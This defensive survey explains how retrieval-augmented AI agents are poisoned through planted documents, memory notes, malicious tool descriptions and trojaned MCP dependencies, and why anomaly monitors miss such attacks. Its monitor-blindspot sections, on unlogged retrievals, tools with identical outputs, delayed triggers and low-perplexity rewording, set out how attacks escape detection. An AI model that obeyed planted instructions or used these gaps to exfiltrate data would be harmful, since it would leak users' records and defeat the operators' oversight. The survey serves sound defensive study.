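# Detecting poisoned data and compromised dependencies in AI agent systems by anomaly monitoring

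## How agent systems take in outside data and code, and how each is compromised

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things such as search files, query a database, send a message or run code. It uses two kinds of outside material, grounding data and dependencies. Grounding data is text that the system looks up while working and treats as evidence, such as documents, web pages and stored memories. Dependencies are outside code that the system installs or calls. An attacker who tampers with either can change what the agent does without touching the model itself. One way to catch such tampering is anomaly monitoring, in which software compares documents, programs and the agent's behaviour with what is normal for them and raises an alarm when any of them differs enough.

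Suppose a retailer gives its customer-service staff an AI assistant. An employee asks how long customers have to return a laptop and how many laptops came back last month, and gets a two-sentence reply. To produce it, the assistant searches the retailer's internal documents for the returns policy and finds in its own saved notes that this employee deals only with the northern stores. It then calls a separate program that counts returns in the sales database. That program runs on code packages from a public registry, and the retailer has never heard of most of their authors.

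### How a document reaches the model

To answer the first half of the question, the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Long before anyone asks a question, software splits every document in the knowledge base, the collection that the system searches, into chunks of perhaps a paragraph or two. A neural network then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings.

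When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the chunks. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacking such systems, writes the similarity score as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)). The networks f_Q and f_T embed the question Q and the text T (some systems use one network for both), and Sim measures how close the two embeddings are, for example by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The system places the k highest-scoring chunks, often five, in the prompt above the question.

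The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a page with the wrong return period scores about as close to the question as the page with the right one. 8kSec, a security training company, points out a further problem, which is that software that splits text purely by character count can produce a chunk that is half official policy and half a stranger's writing, with no single author to trace.

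The agent's memory works in much the same way. The agent writes short notes, and a later search retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Unlike a wiki page, which normally has an editor and a date, a note in memory looks like the agent's own work even if the agent copied the content from an email.

### How outside code reaches the agent

The assistant needs a tool for the second half of the question. Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July that its main developer kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

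An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. The application on the employee's screen (the host) asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the expected inputs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification gives the example of a tool named get_weather with the description "Get current weather information for a location". The model relies on these descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. The host forwards the call to the server, sometimes after asking the user for approval. The server runs its code, and the result goes back into the text the model reads.

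A tool-call log records which tools an agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the July 2026 version of the protocol makes tool names easier to log by putting them in a header that a gateway can read without opening the message. But that version also drops the session identifier, so a monitor has to find another way to link the calls in a task.

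The server is also software that someone must install. An example in the Model Context Protocol documentation starts a file-access server with npx, a command that fetches a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and runs it. The example doesn't specify a version, so a machine without a saved copy downloads whichever release is current at the time, along with all of its dependencies.

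Agents also load skills, which are bundles of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.43 million public skills, nine times as many as three months earlier. A skill may need packages, MCP servers or other skills, but there is no standard place to declare them, so the only trace of a dependency may be a sentence in the instructions. Jia and colleagues built a program to trace these dependencies. They found that about 72% of the npm packages in the skills' dependency graphs, and 73% of those from PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, came in through another skill, where someone who reads only the top skill will not see them.

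### Where an attacker can get in

The simplest way to compromise the retailer's assistant is to plant a document. Someone with edit rights to the company wiki, or with a stolen login, adds a page stating that laptop buyers have a full year to change their minds. This page is a poisoned passage, which is text planted or altered so that a model that retrieves it says or does what the attacker wants. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private sources that can be poisoned this way.

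Poisoned data can reach an agent indirectly, through its memory. For example, an assistant summarises a customer's email that mentions a supposed new rule on refunds, and saves the rule as a note. Weeks later, the note appears in a different conversation, without the email that would have shown where it came from.

An attacker can also use the packages that the MCP server depends on, either by hijacking a release or by publishing a malicious new package. In a hijacked release, the attacker takes over a maintainer's account or publishing process and publishes a new version of a trusted package, as happened to LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models. The package's name, history and most of its code are genuine, so the release may be detectable only by how it differs from the previous version. With a malicious new package, the attacker often chooses a name that resembles a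 popular one and waits for people or agents to install it. Monitoring has no earlier version to compare it with.

Finally, the tool itself may be malicious, in its description or in its code. The model reads a tool's description as part of its input. If the description of the returns counter includes an instruction to attach customers' addresses to every query, the model may comply, and a code scanner finds nothing because the code is harmless. Gaire and colleagues also describe developers who change a tool's definition after the user has installed and accepted it. A tool can also have an accurate description but hidden harmful code. For example, the returns counter could return the right count while sending a copy of the sales table to an outsider. The model receives an ordinary answer, so any evidence is in the code or the network traffic.

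Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must distrust the optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but the client has to work out which servers to trust. Vetting servers one at a time can also miss risks that arise when users combine tools from several servers. As the Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote, "the risk profile is a property of the session". For example, a server that reads private records and another that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they could leak those records.

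### PoisonedRAG, the standard laboratory attack

Much of the laboratory work on poisoned documents starts from PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in February 2024. The attacker, who cannot read the knowledge base or query the model, picks a target question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the knowledge base. Each passage must rank among the top k chunks for the target question (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to give the false answer when the model reads it (the generation condition).

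Zou and colleagues built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. In the version of the attack that assumes no access to the retriever, the first part is the target question itself, because no other text is closer to it. The second part is a short text, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) later showed in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that repeating the question makes the passages unrealistically easy for some detectors to spot.

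The experiment covered 100 questions on each of three collections, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved five passages per question. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. For the three collections, in the same order, it was 97%, 99% and 91% with Google's PaLM 2, and 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4.

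Simpler attacks in the same experiment show what each condition contributes. On the first collection, passages containing only the question reached the model every time but produced the false answer in 3% of cases. The false text without the question filled about half of the retrieved slots and produced the false answer in 69% of cases. On the second collection, the false text alone was retrieved almost every time and always produced the false answer.

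Both the set-up and the scoring favored the attacker. The model read five passages, and the attacker had planted five, so 96% of what it read on the first collection was poisoned and it had almost no other text to compare against. Any reply that contained the false answer counted as a success. When Zou and colleagues read GPT-4's replies on that collection themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

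These results are for models that are now several generations old, and newer attacks need fewer planted texts. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses one per question. In August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several such single-passage attacks, using only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded 30% to 66% of the time on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, depending on the model and the collection. CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a recent update, succeeded 69% to 91% of the time on GPT-5.5.

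Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. In the same tests, the one-passage PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 25% to 44% of the time against the older GPT-4o and 40% to 66% of the time against GPT-5.2. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which used different attacks, found success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4.

### Anomalies, signatures and prevention

Signature matching looks for known signs of an attack, such as a phrase that tells the model to ignore its instructions, the fingerprint of a malicious file, or a web address from an earlier attack. Anomaly monitoring starts from a baseline of what is normal and looks for measurable departures from it, called anomaly signals, in a document, a program or an agent's behaviour.

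The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) searches each retrieved document for phrases typical of planted instructions and measures how far the document's embedding lies from the centre of the batch. The phrase search finds only wording that somebody thought to list, while the distance measure can in principle catch new attacks. However, the distance measure will also flag a harmless document on an unusual subject and miss a planted one that closely resembles the rest of the batch. An attacker who knows about the detector can write a document to resemble the others, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A detector's results against attackers who didn't know about it are a poor guide to how well it will handle adaptive attacks.

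Prevention acts earlier than monitoring and does not depend on noticing anything odd. Gaire and colleagues recommend signed packages and tool definitions, narrow permissions, and provenance, meaning verifiable information about who produced a document or package, and how. The retailer could restrict who edits the returns policy, pin each package to a specific version, and let the MCP server read only one table of the database. Monitoring is most needed for attacks that these measures let through, such as a release signed with a stolen key or a false page written by an employee who is allowed to edit the wiki.

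### Measuring a detector

Detectors make two kinds of error, and a single figure can easily hide one of them. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence that shares its name with other work in the field, includes a classifier that judges documents by their text alone. Its results on one collection, scaled to 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 harmless documents, come to roughly these counts:

| | Poisoned | Harmless |
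|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 228 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 772 | 960 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector fails to flag, here 772 of 1,000, or 77%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 228 of 268, or 85%. Precision alone would be misleading, because this classifier misses more than three-quarters of the poisoned documents. The 85% also depends on having equal numbers of poisoned and harmless documents; where attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

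Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. A detector's operating point is the threshold it runs at, together with the resulting miss and false-positive rates. AUROC, another common measure, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The classifier in the table reached an AUROC of 0.69.

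A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold its operator has set. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on poisoned medical texts padded to normal length with meaningless filler. Its AUROC was 0.953, and it missed 32% of the poisoned texts when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless ones. At the operating threshold they had fixed beforehand, it missed 98.6%. The padding had lowered the scores of nearly all the poisoned texts below that threshold, but most still scored higher than nearly all the harmless ones.

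## What a monitor can detect in principle

An operator can correct a badly set threshold, but other failures would persist with any detector, either because the attack leaves nothing unusual in the data the monitor reads or because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real detections. One argument that monitoring can work, at least for poisoned documents, is that a planted text that changes the agent's answer must have had an unusual influence on it.

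### Influence should leave a trace

Suppose the retailer's assistant retrieves ten passages about laptop returns. Nine give the true limit of 30 days, and a poisoned one gives a year. If the assistant answers "a year", deleting the poisoned passage would change the answer, but deleting any one of the others probably would not. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that if a few poisoned passages control the answer, they must affect the model more than the clean ones do, and a defender may be able to measure the difference.

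In the Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game, an adversary writes poisoned passages, a defender tries to spot them, and a neutral arbiter runs the rounds. The adversary may poison at most a fraction ε of the k passages the system retrieves. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is one passage.

1. The arbiter draws a question and a false target answer, and retrieves the k passages that the system would normally find.
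2. The adversary, who knows the whole system and every document in the knowledge base, writes poisoned passages meant to produce the target answer. The adversary can add text but can't change or delete what is already there.
3. The arbiter adds the poisoned passages to the knowledge base and retrieves again, which gives a corrupted set.
4. The arbiter puts the clean and corrupted sets in random order and hands both to the defender, along with the question. The defender, who has no access to the knowledge base, picks the set that seems corrupted.

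The defender's advantage is |Pr[win] − 1/2|. It is 0 for a defender who guesses at random and 1/2 for one who is always right or always wrong, since reversing every wrong choice would make it correct. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing time (formally, polynomial time) has an advantage above τ. A perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0.

Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that roughly indicate how much it draws on each part of its input. The defender won 78% of rounds on average against existing attacks, an advantage of 0.28.

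The game defines stealth but does not prove that successful attacks lack it. Choudhary and colleagues believe the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, but they leave open whether an attacker could hide the influence so well that finding it would take impossibly long. They describe attention as a proxy for influence, not a measure of cause. When they designed attacks to even out the attention, some got past their filter, with success rates of up to 35%.

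The game is also easier than real monitoring because its defender compares a clean and a corrupted result for the same question, knowing that one of them is corrupted. A deployed monitor receives only one result, which is usually clean, and has to decide whether it is unusual enough to justify an alarm.

Even as an informal argument, this depends on four assumptions. One is that poisoned passages are a minority of what the system retrieves. If six passages give one return period and four give another, the split doesn't show which group the attacker wrote, so the defender needs a source of truth outside the retrieved set. PoisonedRAG's original experiment mostly doesn't meet this assumption, because the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved only five.

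Detecting a poisoned passage by its lopsided influence on the answer also requires that the honest passages agree on the right answer and that at least two of them support it. A company wiki may not meet this condition, since it may well have only one page on laptop returns. Even with no attacker involved, that page supplies the whole answer, so its influence is lopsided and a filter may remove it. If an attacker adds one page that contradicts it, the evidence is split one to one, and Choudhary and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind can resolve such a split without outside information. If the attacker's page is the only one on the topic, it has no honest passage to outweigh.

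A genuine policy change causes a similar problem. On the day the retailer extends its return period, one new page should outweigh nine old ones. Unusual influence is therefore a reason to check a document, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

The defender also needs attention weights, which the providers of closed models don't normally release. Choudhary and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same passages through a smaller open model and using its attention weights instead. Finally, the attack must target the content of the answer, because their method detects words that state or imply the false answer. They did not test it on passages that change the tone of a reply or extract private data.

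### What a tool-call log leaves out

A monitor can't trace an action back to a text without some record that the text reached the model, however much influence the text had. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examines this problem for monitors that read only an agent's tool-call log. For these monitors, tracing depends on whether fetching something from memory creates an entry in that log, which Leong calls retrieval observability.

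In some systems, the agent looks up notes by calling a tool, and the log records the call. In others, the framework (the software that runs the agent and assembles its prompts) searches the notes and inserts the best matches before the model starts. The log has no entry for this search because the agent made no call.

Suppose an attacker has planted a note telling the retailer's assistant to copy every returns report to an outside address. In both of these sessions, the assistant sends the copy:

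| Tool-call log | What the logged lookup returned | How the planted note reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| look up note → draft email → send email | The planted note | Through the logged lookup |
| look up note → draft email → send email | A harmless note about store hours | The framework inserted it, with no log entry |

The two logs are identical, so no program that reads only the sequence of calls can tell the sessions apart, however much training data it has. In the second session, an investigator relying on the log would suspect the note about store hours. In 12 of 40 successful attacks in one of Leong's experiments, the agent looked up unrelated notes before acting. An agent might also look up nothing, and the log would then show only the email.

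Leong works out when a log is guaranteed to contain a retrieval before the harmful action. The events of a session form a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that uses its output. The guarantee holds if every path from the stored poison to the action passes through a logged retrieval, and the agent has no other way of getting the information, such as guessing the outside address from the title of a note. A single unlogged path breaks the guarantee, because an attacker can use it.

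Even then, the log records events and their times but not which events caused which, so it can show that a lookup came before the email but not that the email used the result. Uncompromised agents also look things up before sending emails. An earlier version of Leong's paper treated the condition as sufficient for tracing an attack to its source. Leong has since withdrawn that claim and now maintains only that some retrieval will appear in the log.

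The limit applies to one kind of evidence. A monitor that reads embeddings or the model's internal state may still detect the planted note. The tool-call log may contain other evidence, such as the call that saved the note or, if the log records inputs, the address on the email.

Leong's remedy is to make the framework log its own retrievals. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already has a format for this. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a retrieval entry, separate from the entry for a tool call, that can identify the data source. The retrieval format still has "Development" status, and it includes the list of retrieved documents, with their identifiers and relevance scores, only if the operator opts in. Otherwise, the operator could learn that the framework searched the notes but not which notes it found.

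With the list, someone investigating the second session could open the planted note and find the outside address in it. That match would be much stronger evidence than the order of events, but it wouldn't prove that the model acted on the note.

### Compromised tools that give the right answers

Recording every input and output in full would not expose every compromised tool. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, study tools like the returns counter that gives the right count while leaking the sales table. They call such a tool an MCP Tool Trojan and define it by comparison with a harmless original. Let t₀ be the original and t the compromised version. I is a tool's interface, meaning its name, description and input and output schema, and O(t, x) is what t returns for input x. Then:

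I(t) = I(t₀), and O(t, x) = O(t₀, x) for every input x.

A compromised tool does its stated job but also performs a covert action, such as sending data to an outsider or exploring the internal network. One test tool returns the correct time while copying the configurations of network devices.

Inspecting interfaces, inputs and outputs therefore cannot separate the two versions. The inspector receives the same information from both, so it must flag both equally often. If it catches 90% of compromised tools, it also flags 90% of their harmless originals, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Using a more capable language model as the inspector does not change this.

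The argument depends on the outputs being identical, and only some attackers can achieve their goals under that condition. For example, a returns counter built to mislead the retailer has to give a wrong count, which someone with an independent count could notice. The argument also doesn't cover malicious instructions in a tool's description or output. Those work only if they enter the model's input, so an inspector can read them too.

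The retailer can still observe everything the tool does besides answering. It can find the harmful addition in the tool's code if it can get the code and knows where to look. When the tool runs, it may open files, start other programs or connect to the network. Yuan and colleagues monitor the network, reasoning that stealing data, probing other machines and contacting an attacker's server all produce traffic. Their monitor runs on the same machine as the agent and its tools and sends web traffic through a local proxy that decrypts it.

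Yuan and colleagues describe gaps in this approach, too. A tool that only deletes local files produces no suspicious traffic. The monitor also can't detect misuse of queries sent to a tool hosted on someone else's server, because the retailer sends them there in normal use and anything the server's owner does with them afterwards happens outside the retailer's network. Hidden code that waits for a date or a particular condition produces no traffic to detect until it runs. Yuan and colleagues tested hidden code that runs on every call and left this delayed kind to future work.

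The traffic also has to differ from what the tool normally produces. A weather tool must contact an outside service to do its job. If hidden code in the tool sent stolen data to that same service, the destination would be the usual one, so the monitor would have to detect a change in the content or amount of the traffic.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if an attack leaves a trace and a detector is good at finding it, most of the detector's alarms may be false, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored items that are attacks. People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge how much an alarm means, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this to systems that detect computer break-ins.

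Let π be the base rate, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate. Out of all monitored items, a share πd are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless items that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both, which is Bayes' rule:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Take a collection of a million documents in which one in 10,000 is poisoned. A detector that catches 95% of poisoned documents and flags 1% of harmless ones gives these counts:

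| | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to examine about 106 alarms for each poisoned document found. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless documents, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. The ShieldNet test set is even further from real conditions. About 95% of its items are malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of about 95%. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report measures on which such a program would score poorly.

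Reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching more attacks does. Leong did the same calculation for a detector that catches 98% of attacks and got a precision of 0.97%, and even a perfect catch rate would give only 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision in the example to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about as low as the base rate, or about one harmless document flagged in every 10,500.

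The fuller journal version of Axelsson's argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alerts would be real intrusions. If it flagged one harmless event in 1,000, about 2% would be.

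Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. He inferred this from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because no experiments on security staff existed at the time. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is false half the time.

The formula is a theorem, but its inputs are uncertain. The rate of one poisoned page in 10,000 is only an illustration, and precision depends heavily on it. If the retailer ran the same detector only on pages edited by new accounts, and one in 100 of those was poisoned, precision would be 49%. However, it would miss every poisoned page that came from an established account.

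Running a second detector with the same error rates on the documents flagged by the first would raise precision in the original example from 0.9% to 47%, but only if their errors are independent. Two detectors that both react to unusual vocabulary will flag many of the same harmless documents.

False-positive rates measured in the laboratory may also be too low. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency, detection fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson, who reviewed the evaluation, suspected this was because the testers had varied only the attacks, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar but harmless traffic. Axelsson could not check this because the data were not available.

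The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one item. At a 1% false-positive rate, checking 10,000 documents once, as they enter the knowledge base, produces about 100 false alarms in total. Checking ten retrieved passages for each of 100,000 questions a day produces about 10,000 false alarms every day, many of them about the same documents.

How much these false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. If a person has to investigate each alarm, a precision of 0.9% is probably unworkable. If the system just leaves the flagged passage out of the prompt, a false alarm may do almost no harm. Choudhary and colleagues set their threshold to favour catching attacks because losing a few harmless passages rarely changes the answer when most of the others are clean. The answer would change, however, if the lost passage came from the retailer's only page on laptop returns.

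## Experiments on signals in the documents: wording, position and grouping

Many detectors for poisoned documents need no access to the internals of the language model that writes the answer. They score each passage by how natural its wording is, where its embedding lies, or how closely it resembles the other passages in the search results. Their designers tested them mainly on the three collections from the PoisonedRAG experiment: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both built from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, built from web pages. The results below are the designers' own, and other researchers have since re-tested several of the detectors.

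### Unnatural wording

An attacker who knows which retriever a system uses can raise a passage's rank by swapping words in it and keeping the swaps that bring its embedding closer to the target question's, even if they break the grammar. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows a passage that begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign" and ends with a readable claim about school uniforms.

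A language model predicts such strings badly, and perplexity measures how badly. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word of a four-word phrase has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were guessing among ten equally likely words each time. If one of the four is so odd that its probability is 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to 100.

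Kim and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small early model, and removed passages that scored above 200. This filter removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned passages that contained swapped-in words, but only 2% to 87% of those produced by Adversarial Decoding, depending on the collection and the retriever. In that attack, a language model proposes the words and the attacker favours those that read naturally.

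Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, got poor results from a perplexity filter even against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, it caught 59% of the poisoned passages but flagged 70% of the harmless ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Each team made its own poisoned passages and set its own threshold. Kim and colleagues chose a threshold of 200 because earlier attacks of this kind had scored above 1,000 on MS MARCO, but a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have such scores to go by.

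Averaging over a whole passage can also hide a stretch of gibberish. If one half of a passage has a perplexity of 20 and the other half 500, the passage as a whole comes to about 100. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares the two halves. They call it RAGuard, but it is a different system from the layered defence of that name from 2026. It retrieves 15 passages where the system would normally retrieve five, which brings in more harmless text, and computes three scores for each passage R:

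- PD(R) = f(first half) − f(second half)
- PM(R) = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)
- TS(R) = the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question

Here f is the logarithm of perplexity. PM is meant to catch passages with two gibberish halves, whose difference is therefore small. To set the thresholds, RAGuard computes the same scores for 1,000 random texts from the knowledge base. It removes a passage if its PD falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample, or if its PM or TS falls in the highest 2.5%.

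Against PoisonedRAG, RAGuard missed 3% to 8% of poisoned passages and flagged 2% to 10% of harmless ones. That was across five collections, the usual three plus two enlarged with texts that a language model had rewritten. Cheng and colleagues also switched off some of the scores to see what each contributed. On Natural Questions they report:

| Scores in use | Poisoned passages missed | Harmless passages flagged |
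|---|---|---|
| PD and PM | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| TS only | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| PD and TS | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| PM and TS | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| All three | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The false-positive rates in this table are inconsistent. One suspicious score is enough to remove a passage, so adding a score can only add alarms. Based on the first two rows, the full detector should flag between 4.7% and 9.0% of harmless passages, but the reported figure is 2.8%. The rate for PD and TS shouldn't exceed 9.0% either, but it is reported as 40%. The thresholds may have changed between runs, but Cheng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancies, and the full detector's low false-positive rate needs confirmation.

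They also tested RAGuard on two kinds of reworded poisoned passages. RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of those written by GPT-4, but only 1% to 2% of those that people rewrote to resemble clean text, which is fewer than it missed in the original attack. This is odd because RAGuard looks for unnatural text, and the results don't show which of its three scores caught the rewritten passages. The attacker didn't optimise the wording against the scores in either test, so an attacker who did might evade detection more often.

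Kim and colleagues look for individual words that are out of place. Their detector, GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

1. For each token in a retrieved passage, it calculates how strongly a small change to that token would change the passage's similarity to the question. It keeps up to ten tokens with the strongest effect.
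2. It hides each of these tokens in turn and has BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities, and removes the passage if this average is less than a tenth of the average for 1,000 questions' known relevant documents.

A word that an attacker inserted only to get a passage retrieved should strongly affect the passage's similarity to the query and be nearly impossible to guess from the surrounding text. GMTP looks for words with both properties. In the experiments, the average probability of guessing the words it checked was below 1% for poisoned passages and between 14% and 34% for harmless ones. GMTP removed 97% to 100% of the poisoned passages that the search had returned, including the more fluent ones from Adversarial Decoding, and flagged 2% to 5% of harmless passages.

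Even at that false-positive rate, GMTP reduced the share of correct answers on MS MARCO from 40.5% to 34.5% in one comparison without any poison, presumably because it removed some passages that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the share fell by one percentage point. GMTP also needs the retriever's gradients, which it uses in its first step, and a company that gets its embeddings from an outside provider may not have access to those gradients.

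An attacker can get more poisoned passages past GMTP by optimising fewer tokens in each one. Kim and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one optimised token per passage instead of 30. On Natural Questions, the search returned 282 of the 1,000 planted passages, down from 773, but GMTP removed only half of them. About 140 reached the model, compared with almost none in the 30-token attack.

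The GMTP paper did not test the method on false statements written without optimisation. It points out that an attacker couldn't be sure the search would return such text. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, though, the search often returned plain false text. Neither perplexity nor GMTP has much to detect in a fluent false sentence, such as one giving laptop buyers a year to return their purchase, because nothing is wrong with its wording.

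### Position in embedding space

Closeness to the question does not reliably separate poisoned passages from genuine ones. The search returns the closest passages, so a poisoned passage has to be among them, but the best genuine answer usually is too. A help page headed "How long do I have to return a laptop?" could match an employee's question almost word for word. An alarm strict enough to catch every poisoned passage would remove pages like that one first, and an attacker could avoid a looser alarm by making the poisoned passage only as close to the question as a good genuine page.

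RAGuard's similarity score, used alone, missed 31% of poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 50% on HotpotQA and 80% on MS MARCO. It is unclear how Cheng and colleagues set the score's threshold, because the one they describe would flag nearly every retrieved passage. A search that picks 15 passages out of millions will return only passages closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts.

Other methods compare a document's embedding with those of other documents. The simplest measures the distance from the centre of the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* defines this score as

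d(x) = 1 − cos(e_x, ē)

where e_x is the document's embedding and ē is the average embedding of the whole collection. An attacker who writes for one particular question may end up far from the average. In a collection that covers many subjects, however, most documents are far from the average too. A false page on laptop returns would lie about as far from the centre as the true pages on laptop returns.

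Another simple score is the length (norm) of the embedding vector. Kim and colleagues found that filtering by this score removed 95% to 100% of poisoned passages when the retriever was Contriever, but almost none in most tests with another retriever, DPR. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference. It suggests that the filter may have been detecting document length, because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings.

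Xian and colleagues studied poison made by appending a text to a copy of the target question, mostly in medicine. They wanted to know why such a document still ranks so high when most of it may be about something else. They found that appending the text moves the embedding almost at right angles to the question's embedding, with average angles between 93° and 99°. If f(q) is the embedding of the question and v is the shift, the similarity score is

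f(q) · (f(q) + v) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

because the dot product of two vectors at right angles is zero. For example, if the question is at (2, 0) and the appended text moves the document to (2, 1), the dot product with the question is 4 both before and after. The poisoned document therefore scores about as high as an exact copy of the question. Harmless passages came nowhere near this. With Contriever, the top five scored on average only 15% to 28% as high as a copy of the question would.

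The shift does move the document in directions where harmless documents may vary little, and Xian and colleagues built a detector on this. The defender first collects clean documents related to the questions that need protection, called the anchor set. The score for a new document with embedding X is its squared Mahalanobis distance from them,

s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)

where μ is the average embedding of the anchor set and Σ describes how much the anchors vary in each direction. Suppose the anchors typically vary by 0.5 along one direction and by 0.05 along another. A document that is 0.5 away from the average along the first direction gets a score of 1. The same distance along the second gives a score of 100, although ordinary distance would treat the two documents alike. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so estimates of Σ from limited data are unstable, and Xian and colleagues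 steady them by mixing in a small amount of equal variation in every direction.

The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the anchors. In tests on three medical collections, it caught over 98% of poisoned documents with two of the three retrievers, while checking the length of the embedding caught less than half. With the third, Contriever, both methods caught over 95%. The detector also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

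By design, this threshold flags about 5% of the anchors. The rate for new harmless documents could be much higher if they cover subjects missing from the anchor set. The poison was also fairly easy to distinguish. Every document in the main tests contained the target question, and four of the five kinds of appended text, such as a student's contact details, had nothing to do with medicine. Xian and colleagues tested rephrased questions only to see whether the search would still return the poisoned documents, which it usually did. They did not run the detector on paraphrased poison.

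### How the collection changes what is unusual

*Semantic Chameleon* compares a question-and-answer site about computer security with a set of Wikipedia articles, which has a very different vocabulary. The planted documents gave instructions for tasks such as bypassing a login system. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are routine on the security site but rare in Wikipedia.

One of the paper's scores averages the rarity of a document's words, where a word's rarity is the natural logarithm of (all documents ÷ documents that contain the word). If "bypass" appears in one of every ten posts on the security site and one of every thousand encyclopedia articles, its rarity is 2.3 on the security site and 6.9 in the encyclopedia, so planted text that looks ordinary on the site looks suspicious in the encyclopedia. The paper reports that detection difficulty differed by a factor of 13 to 62 between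 the two collections, but it calls this part of the work exploratory.

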